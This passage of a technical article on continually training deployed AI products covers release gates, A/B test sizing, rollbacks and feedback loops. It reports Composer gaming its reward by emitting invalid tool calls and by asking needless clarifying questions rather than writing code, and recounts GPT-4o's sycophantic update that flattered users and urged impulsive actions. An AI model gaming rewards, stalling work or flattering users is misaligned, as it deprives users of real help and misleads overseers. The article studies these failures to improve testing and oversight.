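where π_old is the probability under the version that produced the response. This is the same idea as inverse-propensity weighting. Each old "wait" counts as 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each old question about the code counts as 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a few unusual customers can decide the result. Long responses are worse, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the new model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole response is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000.

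Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, a research system for training on live conversations, use a standard way to limit such ratios. Each part of the response contributes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

to the objective, where A is how much better the outcome was than expected and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the contribution stops growing once ρ reaches 1.2, so training gains nothing by pushing that part's probability up further. Clipping prevents huge steps, but it can't supply examples of new behaviour that the old data lacks.

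Using only on-policy data leaves expensive processors idle while users produce the next batch. Composer's simulated training therefore generates new sessions while the weights are being updated, so some sessions come from a slightly older checkpoint. Dzhulgakov estimates that this overlap reduces learning by a few percent, but that keeping the processors busy more than makes up for the loss.

Training can adjust the wrong parts of a model even when the data comes from the right checkpoint. Composer 2 uses only a few parts of its network, called experts, for each token. Tiny rounding differences can cause the training program to select and adjust different experts from the ones that produced the response. Cursor avoids this by recording which experts the model used and making the training program use the same ones.

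### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer learns in simulated coding sessions before it learns from users. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in the Sequoia Capital interview that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't give feedback. Live training also exposes customers to the model's strange responses, which would only waste some computing time in simulation.

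A program can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than it can simulate the programmer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor avoids this problem by training on real sessions. The company collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites and releases it if they show no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

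One of those test suites, CursorBench, uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. CursorBench is therefore more realistic, but engineers at one software company aren't typical of all Cursor's users. A few hours of testing can also easily miss rare faults.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test with an earlier model, Composer 1.5, for users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model:

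| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are modest. Cursor doesn't publish the starting values, so the ones here are invented. If the figures are relative changes, the share of edits that stay in the code would rise from 80% to about 82%, and the share of dissatisfied follow-ups would fall from 10% to 9.7%. Cursor also doesn't give the size or length of the test, the uncertainty of the results or the number of training cycles they cover. The results are the company's own, and no one outside has checked them. The first two measures also resemble the reactions that live training rewards, so they show that training can change those reactions but are weaker evidence that the code improved.

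### Two ways Composer avoided penalties

The first reward hack involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which a call was invalid. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Training made ordinary failed attempts less likely but did not penalize invalid calls, so invalid calls became more common by comparison. This imbalance is enough to explain the behavior, although Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate.

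Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt has an expected reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, while a broken call effectively gets 0. Breaking the call therefore has the higher expected reward whenever p is below 0.5. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the training data as negative examples. In this example, each would get −1, which is never better than the expected reward of an honest attempt.

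The second reward hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking the user for clarification instead. Some of these questions would have been useful, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking and write the code. Jackson and colleagues say that, without intervention, the share of responses with edits falls steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of edits stabilised, but hasn't published the new formula.

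A flat penalty for questions would also discourage the useful ones. One alternative is to reward the whole task, including what happens after the user answers, and subtract a small amount for the interruption. Suppose an immediate edit has a 40% chance of success, which gives an expected reward of 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and asking a question subtracts 0.2. If the answer raises the chance to 90%, the expected reward for asking is 2 × 0.9 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the answer doesn't change the chance, the expected reward for asking is −0.4, so the model should edit without asking. The delivery assistant would need a similar rule, or it might learn to ask customers for more details whenever a question looks difficult.

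Cursor also had to correct odd habits that Composer developed in simulated training. The model sometimes put long passages of reasoning into code comments, or used no tool except the command line. Live training gives it many more weaknesses to exploit, because an error anywhere in the software that collects users' reactions and computes rewards can let it earn more reward.

### When real users expose cheating

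Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, while real users complain when their work doesn't get done. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" for Cursor's engineers.

That argument holds when users notice the harm and the reward reflects it. If Composer deletes a file a programmer needs, she will probably undo the edit and complain. Both reactions can lower the reward, so training makes the mistake less likely.

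In two of Cursor's own examples, programmers could see that a tool call had failed or that Composer kept asking questions, but neither lowered Composer's reward. Someone had to look for the evidence in real use, and engineers then had to change how they calculated the reward or selected the data before training could correct the behaviour.

Even a perfect record of users' reactions doesn't reveal harm that they haven't noticed. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw in the code may stay hidden for months. Users may also miss that the answer about the €90 jacket is false. If that answer gets an average reward of 0.9 and the correct one gets 0.7, more live training makes the false answer more likely. Other checks, such as hidden software tests for code, have to find these errors.

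Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer before a user returns, which would make feedback less frequent but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. This should reveal some failures that the user would miss in a quick look at an edit. Longer tasks would also lengthen the training cycle, and a user who returns to find 50 changed files may check them less carefully than they would a single edit.

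### How new training erases old learning

Catastrophic forgetting can occur even when a model has enough capacity for both old and new tasks. For example, suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its old task has inputs (1, 1) and the correct answer 2, which the weights (1, 1) produce. Its new task has inputs (1, 0) and the correct answer 0. Training on the new task alone changes only w₁, because x₂ is zero, and ends with the weights (0, 1). The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old task has fallen from 2 to 1. The weights (0, 2) would solve both tasks, but they fit the new data no better than (0, 1), so training on that data alone does not favor them.

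One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the tiny model, this leads to (0, 2). The company must keep old examples, which may include private conversations, and remove any examples that have become wrong. If the delivery company replays last year's customs answers, it will teach the assistant the abolished duty exemption again.

A low learning rate or a penalty for moving away from the old model can also limit the change. If a penalty stops w₁ halfway, at 0.5, the old answer is 1.5 and the new one is 0.5, so both are partly wrong. Some methods instead protect the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This works better when the new task can use other weights, which isn't possible in this example.

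Separate adapters, such as those from low-rank adaptation, leave the original weights unchanged. The tiny model would keep its weights at (1, 1) and subtract 1 from w₁ only for the new task, so it would get both answers right. But the product must identify which task it is handling, and an adapter that keeps training can still overwrite what it learned earlier.

The company can also retrain from the original model, using all the examples it still wants. This takes the most computing time, but the new version doesn't inherit side effects accumulated over earlier updates. It can still lose abilities that the examples don't cover.

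### Learning from a hundred conversations

CLaaS, a system by Fallah and colleagues, combines replay with a low-rank adapter. It stores conversations with their rewards, trains the adapter in the background and loads the new version while the model keeps running. The researchers tested it with Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model that had to follow complex rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted its messages as Qwen3-8B improved. Before any training, the attacking model had cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%.

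The defender went through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. The best version of CLaaS learned from written feedback as well as a score, and raised final success to 75.2%. Two methods that learned only from the score reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Putting past examples in the prompt resulted in 24.1%, slightly worse than no learning, although a better system of notes might have done more. Because the 75.2% figure includes scenarios from training, a better guide to performance on new cases is the best version's average of 61.2% on groups it hadn't yet trained on. It also forgot less, losing an average of 4.2 percentage points from its best earlier results, compared with 8.9 for examples in the prompt.

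Fallah and colleagues also varied how many updates a conversation remained available for training. With one method that learned only from the score, results improved as the limit rose to 25 updates, but training collapsed at 50. The best method still worked at 50. Older data is therefore useful when conversations are scarce, but the right limit depends on the training method.

This setting is quite different from a real product, because another model played all the users and an automatic checker decided whether each response had followed the rules. The delivery company has no such checker for most of its conversations. A model that trains on conversations with hostile users also needs a reward those users can't influence, which rules out a thumbs-up.

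### Moving notes into the weights

Training can also work without a reward. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, have a model write notes about its own experience and then train it to behave as though it still had those notes in its prompt. If e is the notes, x is the situation and π_old is the model before training, the method minimises

KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_old(· | e, x))

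The dot stands for all possible next tokens. The model being trained writes its own response, which makes the training on-policy, but it doesn't have the notes in its input. It learns to match the probabilities that the old model produces when given the notes. The improved model then collects new experience, and the process repeats.

The researchers tested this on two small text games without giving the model the rules. In Frozen Lake, it had to cross a three-by-three grid with two holes. A model with 1.7 billion weights won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its notes in the prompt and 31.1% after training on them. With notes from a larger model, it won only 22.7% after training. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, training on notes raised a different model's win rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on raw records of its games raised it only to 7.8%.

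Dong and colleagues also measured forgetting with a separate test of instruction following. The model's score stayed close to the original when it trained on its own responses, but clearly fell when it trained on responses written by the version with notes. On-policy training therefore helped preserve other abilities, at least in this experiment.

A game shows immediately when the player has hit a wall or fallen into a hole, and its rules never change. The delivery company's customers write "OK, thanks anyway" instead of saying plainly that an answer failed, and customs rules change over time. Training could therefore put a mistaken note into the weights, where staff can no longer read or delete it. Dong and colleagues also did not work with real users, and each training round required 1,280 or 6,400 recorded games. The method would suit notes that have passed weeks of checks better than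 notes from yesterday's conversations.

### Starting again from the original model

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Fastino Labs that retrains a small model from its original version each time, instead of building each update on the last. An agent sorts the model's failures by cause and discards examples that would teach it something false. It combines corrected failures with similar cases that need a different answer, and adds replayed examples if the model has already had special training. It then trains a new version and rejects it if more than two previously correct answers in a test sample become wrong.

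The system's largest reported advantage came in a simulation of three waves of use, in which a growing share of the logs, up to 40%, contained examples that would teach the wrong behaviour. On a set of trivia questions, the agent ended at 76.1% and simple retraining on everything at 33.1%, a gap of 43 percentage points. But simple retraining had scored only 34.0% before any bad data arrived, so it lost less than one point. On a set of science questions, it improved from 52.9% to 55.8%.

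A fairer comparison gave every method correct answers for all its training examples. The agent scored 72.2% on 572 maths problems, compared with about 64% for retraining on everything and 71.2% for training on clean examples only. Filtering bad data clearly helped, but the agent's lead over training on clean examples only was about six problems, which could be chance.

Atreja and colleagues also tested the system on a model that sorts customers' requests into 30 categories, such as translation or flight status. Before retraining, the model answered 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly (84.9%). Afterwards, it answered 450 of the 453 failed requests correctly (99.3%), along with 197 of 198 sampled requests that it had previously got right. The two percentages cover different sets of requests, and the training data included corrected versions of the failures. The model could therefore learn those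 corrections without losing much else, but the test did not measure how well it would handle new requests. When the agent added 17 more examples to fix the last few errors, the score fell to 98.5%, so the agent restored the previous version.

These requests came from a public benchmark, and the maths and trivia logs were synthetic. Atreja and colleagues also had a reliable answer for each request, which real services often lack. Still, the delivery company could use a similar process once a month. Its 60,000 monthly handovers contain many staff corrections, and it could train a fresh adapter on a checked selection of these corrections. If staff later find errors in the customs corrections, they can delete those examples and train again from the original model. With five-hour updates, removing the same errors after a month could mean returning to the checkpoint before they appeared and repeating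 every later cycle.

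## Testing, releasing and reversing an update

Teams usually arrange the release gate so that the cheap checks, which involve no customers, come first.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Duplicates, wrong corrections, outdated facts | A mistake that all the data shares |
| Fixed tests | Loss of things the assistant used to do well | Faults nobody has written a test for |
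| Tests on recent failures | A fix that doesn't work, or works only on the cases behind it | Side effects on other questions |
| Running unseen beside the live version | Crashes, delays, higher costs, unexpected changes in advice | Customers' reactions |
| Release to a small share of customers | Severe or common faults in real use | Rare faults and small losses |
| Randomised comparison | Small average changes in whatever the company measures | Harm that the measures leave out |
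| Full release | Rare faults, and overloads that occur only when everyone has the update | Harm that nobody records |

Suppose the delivery company wants to release the instruction to check for a missing customs code when a parcel's status is "awaiting documents". For the data check, a member of staff reads the complaints that led to the instruction and confirms that a missing code was the cause. If the update changed the model's weights, a program would also remove any training example that appears in the tests, because the model could pass those tests from memory.

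For the fixed tests, the company replays 1,000 stored conversations through the current version and the new one. Both versions answer the same questions, so only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. Suppose the current version alone is right on b questions and the new version alone on c. If the versions are equally good, b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, which is the basis of McNemar's test. With b = 25 and c = 15, the new version gets ten fewer answers right, but a gap that large would occur by chance 15% of the time. With b = 12 and c = 2, the gap is also ten, but it would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

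A replayed conversation works only until the new version gives a different reply, because the customer's later messages were responses to the old version. If the new version asks about a customs code and the old one didn't, the rest of the recording no longer fits. The company can either grade only the first reply that differs or have a model play the customer from that point.

Tests on recent failures should use cases that the writer of the update hasn't seen. If the developer wrote the instruction after reading 40 of the week's 60 complaints, the other 20 can test it. Success on 18 of them is compatible with a true success rate from 68% to 99%. The test should also include conversations in which "awaiting documents" had another cause, because otherwise an assistant that always blames the customs code would pass. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a similar test for ChatGPT,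 built from conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors.

In the next step, often called shadow running, the new version answers live requests but customers see only the current version's replies. If the two versions give clearly different advice in 3% of 10,000 daily conversations, staff can concentrate on those 300. Engineers must disconnect the new version's tools, or it will pay refunds a second time and store notes about replies that customers never saw.

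The company then gives the new version to 5% of customers, who have about 500 conversations a day. It assigns versions by customer rather than by conversation, so that someone who comes back annoyed gets the same version again. A fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 has a 39% chance of occurring on the first day. The company needs about 3,000 conversations, or six days, for a 95% chance of at least one case, and someone still has to recognise it.

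### How many conversations a comparison needs

A randomised comparison, or A/B test, runs both versions over the same days. Comparing this week with last week would be easier, but a port strike or the Christmas rush can change the resolved share more than an update does. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the resolved shares under the two versions. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a test that looks for changes in either direction. The value 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 80% to 79%,

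n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1659) / 0.01² ≈ 25,600

The two groups together need about 51,200 conversations, which is five days of the assistant's entire traffic. Halving the difference makes the test about four times as long:

| Resolved share falls from 80% to | Conversations per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,100 | 5 hours |
| 78% | 6,500 | 31 hours |
| 79% | 25,600 | 5 days |
| 79.5% | 101,400 | 20 days |

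If the company released an update every five hours, it could detect only falls of about five points or more before the next one. Cursor has much more traffic for judging Composer in its own five-hour cycles, but the same formula applies. The times in the table also assume that each version gets half the traffic. With 5% of customers on the new version, detecting a one-point fall takes 27 days, so the small release can't replace the comparison.

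Checking the results too often makes false alarms more likely. If someone looks every day for five days and stops as soon as the difference passes the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. The company can instead wait until it has the planned number of conversations, or use a threshold of about 1.6% at each of the five looks. It may also need more conversations than the formula suggests, because repeat conversations with the same customer aren't independent.

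An update's effect on small groups of customers is much harder to judge. With 100 customs conversations a day, the company would need well over a year to detect a one-point fall, though a fall from 80% to 60% would show within two days. Looking at many groups separately also brings back the problem of false alarms. If the company tests 20 groups at the 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to have changed even if the update did nothing. An alarm in one group is therefore a reason to read its conversations before deciding anything.

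### Small errors that add up

Suppose an automated system proposes five updates a day, or 1,825 a year, and none is better than the current version. A test that wrongly passes 5% of such updates will admit about 91 of them. Each will appear to be an improvement in its test, so the reported gains will add up to a year of progress that never happened. Some of the 91 may also do harm that the test doesn't measure. A false-pass rate of 0.1% would admit only about two a year, but each test would need about 2.5 times as many conversations to keep the same power.

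Small permitted losses cause a different problem. A company might accept an update that is slightly worse if it is faster or cheaper. If the gate permits a relative loss of 0.5% per update and every update uses the full allowance, 100 updates leave

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606

of the original performance, a loss of about 39%. The assistant's resolved share would fall from 80% to about 48%. The first update would cost only 0.4 percentage points, and the company would need about a month of traffic to detect that.

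Researchers who study medical products call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated different rules for approving updates to medical software. Bio-creep regularly occurred under simple rules with no guaranteed error rate. Two rules designed to control errors across the whole series of updates limited it, and still approved most of the beneficial changes they would have approved without that control. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees hold only if the data's distribution stays the same. That is a serious limitation for a product that learns in order to keep up with changes in its users and their questions.

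### Comparing with an anchor version

Comparing new versions with an anchor version reveals accumulated losses. After ten updates that each lose 0.5%, the assistant's resolved share is 3.9 points below the anchor's. The company can detect that gap with about 3,500 conversations, or less than nine hours of traffic, although it would probably have missed each loss separately. It can also limit the total loss, for example by letting no version fall more than one point below the anchor, however many updates lie between them.

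The anchor goes out of date. Its old answer about the €90 jacket is now wrong, so if a newer version beats it on that question, the result shows only that the rules have changed. The company should give both versions the current documents and report questions with changed answers separately. When it chooses a new anchor, it should record how that version compares with the old one. Otherwise, each replacement will restore the full allowance.

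Published results for ChatGPT show how much a comparison with the previous version alone can leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives scores for four successive versions of the company's fast chat model. Each score is the share of responses to difficult prompts that did not break OpenAI's content rules. These are four of the eight categories:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
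|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent illicit behaviour | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703* |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant changes from GPT-5.3, the previous version in use, according to McNemar's test. The score for sexual content involving minors has no asterisk, so OpenAI calls it comparable to the previous version's. But the score fell at every step in the series, as the share of rule-breaking responses rose from 7.6% to 19%. The card includes no test of GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.1 and omits the number of prompts, so chance may explain part of the fall. OpenAI also chose prompts that earlier models had handled badly and ran them without the extra filters that protect users, so the figures greatly overstate how often such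 responses reach anyone.

A test also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true success rate of 80% and take the same test of 500 hidden questions. If chance affects each candidate's score independently, the best one will score about 84.5% on the test but only about 80% on fresh questions. Developers who read the failures and write fixes for them make the test unreliable even faster.

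The delivery company could replace a quarter of its questions every month with recent conversations, and keep one set locked away for comparisons with the anchor. Scores on old and new questions aren't comparable, so it should run both the anchor and the current version on each new set. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI also had to replace its older tests because its models had come close to the maximum score. The new tests use harder prompts and simulated conversations that change in response to the model's answers.

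### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to reverse an update to GPT-4o within days, even though it had passed nearly every step of a gate like this one. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Sycophancy is the usual term for this excessive eagerness to agree and please.

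OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them. It evaluated the result with fixed tests of skills such as maths and coding, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.

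OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect.

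The fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, which OpenAI called HH. Users were also more likely to return to it daily, according to four of the more than 40 current and former employees The New York Times interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too keen to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In both accounts, the positive figures outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic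 had developed one in 2022.

A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the test measured whether users liked the responses, and they did. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), the programmer Simon Willison says the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the hands-on testers. After the release, one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A company can't cancel every release that makes someone uneasy, but OpenAI could have turned the testers' unease into a test, for instance by showing the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counting how many each praised.

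The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Complaints started immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Free users got the older version first and paying users were due to follow on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

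The prompt change could be only a partial fix. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that training had embedded the flattery in the model's weights, so new instructions couldn't simply switch it off. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later stated, similarly, that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than further training.

The rollback didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go further back and lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. A sycophancy test that compared both versions with a fixed baseline from before March might have revealed the problem a month earlier.

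### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other tests and A/B experiments. It also said it would block releases over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was imprecise and the A/B results looked good. It promised to value hands-on testing more, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

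OpenAI introduced sycophancy tests. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it reported a score of 0.052 on a fixed test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). But it had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so a better test score was to be expected. Early A/B tests are more informative. In a random sample of live responses, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself and called them preliminary.

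In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that standard tests for future releases would also cover emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the model's 15 August and 3 October versions, and reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The system cards for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant include tests of emotional reliance but no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy, but outsiders can't use those cards to track it across versions.

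OpenAI has also announced small updates. Its *Model Release Notes* lists a 22 January 2026 update that changed only the system prompt and was meant to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. On 10 February, the company announced another update that gave the same model a more measured tone.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI now gives enough weight to warnings that conflict with A/B results. It released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 although the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on sexual content and self-harm. The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol also did significantly worse on simulated self-harm conversations than the version it replaced. In both cases, OpenAI said that it had seen no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during live experiments and that it would investigate the disagreement.

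The live results may be right, because the fixed tests use deliberately difficult cases. But a live experiment can easily miss a change in rare conversations. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves self-harm, and an update doubles the share of bad responses in those conversations from 2% to 4%. Across all conversations, the rate of these bad responses rises from 20 to 40 per million, and detecting that would take about 1.2 million conversations in each group. The GPT-5.3 card doesn't give the size of its live experiment, so readers can't tell whether it was large enough to detect such a change.

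Independent studies suggest that the models themselves have improved. Research from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, a Digital Trends article that relays a Wall Street Journal report. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. But the commercial pressure that favoured HH remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

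### Watching for drift after release

After full release, the company has to watch both the questions and the results. It can measure input drift by comparing the mix of languages or topics with the mix at the time of testing. One common measure is the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the old share of category i and qᵢ is the new share. If Portuguese rises from 1% to 10% of conversations and all other languages together fall from 99% to 90%, the index is about 0.22. Many teams investigate values above 0.2, but that is only a rule of thumb. The assistant may handle Portuguese perfectly well, and the index would stay at zero if a new duty rule made an old answer wrong without changing the mix of questions.

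Detecting outcome drift requires data on results, such as the resolved share, staff grades on random conversations or returned parcels per 1,000 customs questions. A simple alarm checks each day separately. At a true resolved share of 80%, chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about 0.4 points, so the company might set the alarm at 78.8%, three times that distance below the average. If the true share then falls permanently to 79.5%, the alarm will take 25 days on average to go off.

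A cumulative sum finds small, lasting changes sooner by adding up the daily shortfalls:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (80 − xₜ) − 0.25)

Here xₜ is the day's resolved share in per cent, and subtracting 0.25 stops ordinary variation from building up. With an alarm at S = 1.6, the company would notice the same half-point fall after about seven days. Both alarms would go off by mistake about once every two years if the daily figures varied only by chance. Real figures vary more, so the company should set the thresholds from its own past data, as with the error alarms used in triage.

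The overall resolution rate can hide a fault in a small group of conversations. Customs questions make up 1% of conversations, so if the share of them resolved falls from 80% to 40%, the overall rate drops by only 0.4 points. The company should therefore track the rate separately for customs, refunds and each major language.

Some faults are serious enough that software should stop a release automatically. On the first day of the 5% release, the company expects about 100 handovers in 500 conversations. A rule that restores the old version at 130 handovers would stop fewer than one harmless update in 1,000. It would catch 98% of updates that cut the resolved share to 70%, but only about a third of those that cut it to 75%. A single parcel redirected without an identity check should also stop the release, whatever the averages. Missing data should stop it too, because a broken log would otherwise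 look like a day without handovers. After an automatic stop, a person should find the cause before anyone restarts the release.

### What a rollback can and can't undo

A rollback works only if the company can restore the whole product. Each release needs a record of the exact model, instructions, tools, code, settings and memory state, and of the documents the assistant consulted. For trained weights, the record should also identify the training data and the method of computing the reward. If engineers restore last month's instructions but keep a new lookup tool that returns codes those instructions don't explain, they create an untested combination.

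Memory is especially hard to reverse because it keeps changing after a release. Suppose a faulty version writes 3,000 notes in five days, including many instructions to approve refunds. Restoring the old weights leaves those notes in place, and the old model will read them. Restoring the whole memory from before the release would remove them, but it would also erase a customer's new request to leave parcels with a neighbour and might bring back notes that customers had since deleted. A better method is to label every note with the version that wrote it. The company can then set aside the suspect notes and let staff or a tested program return the good ones.

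The faulty version's conversations also stay in the logs. If the next round of training includes its popular refunds as successes, it may reproduce the same behaviour. Engineers should mark these conversations and exclude them from training until someone has checked them, but keep them as test cases.

Other effects are on the customers themselves. Those who got an easy refund may expect another one, and those who received bad advice may avoid the assistant even after it improves. Similarly, when the less validating GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model, some users complained that it was colder and felt that they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

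A rollback does not reverse actions, such as the return of a parcel after wrong customs advice. The company can use the version labels in its traces to find everyone who got that advice. Staff should contact the most recent of these customers first, because their parcels may still be in the warehouse. A short delay before actions such as large refunds or changes of address take effect gives staff time to cancel them.

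Rolling back an update can also restore errors that the newer version had fixed. Suppose one release contains both the new duty rule and a harmful change to refunds. Rolling it back undoes the refund change but restores the false answer about the €90 jacket. Releasing the two changes separately or keeping current rules in documents that every version reads avoids this problem.

The company should practise a rollback before it needs one. If it keeps the previous version loaded, it may be able to switch customers back within minutes. It should keep that version for at least two weeks, because delivery results take that long to arrive and some faults will not be visible until then.

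## When the product shapes the data it learns from

Retraining on fresh data can make a product worse even when nobody cheats and every record is accurate, because the product's own decisions helped produce the records. Suppose the delivery company's assistant offers customers a parcel locker or home delivery, and lists first whichever option more people chose last month. Customers have no overall preference, but 70% of them take the first option on the list. If lockers lead by 51% to 49% after the first month, their share rises to 70% in the second and stays there. The log of these choices is accurate, but a model trained on it will learn that customers prefer lockers, although the order of the list caused the whole difference.

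*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics of such feedback loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training assumes that the data comes from one fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution D(θ) depends on θ, the weights of the model in use. Each retraining chooses new weights that suit the data the previous version produced:

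θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here z is a record, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) and E is the average over records.

### When retraining settles

In an invented example, the delivery company predicts how many customers an hour will collect parcels from a pick-up point. It assigns more staff when the prediction is high, and shorter queues attract more customers. If the prediction is θ, the average number of customers is 10 + 0.5θ. With squared loss, (y − θ)², the best single prediction for a set of records is their average, so each retraining gives

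θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ

If the first prediction is 10, the next three are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and the distance to 20 halves each time. When the model predicts 20 customers, 20 come, so further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

If customers react more strongly and the average is 10 + 1.2θ, the predictions go from 10 to 22, 36.4, 53.7 and 74.4. Each prediction is too low, so retraining raises it, and the higher prediction then brings in even more customers. A real pick-up point would eventually run out of customers or space, but the company might hire far too many people first.

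Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

The condition rests on three assumptions:

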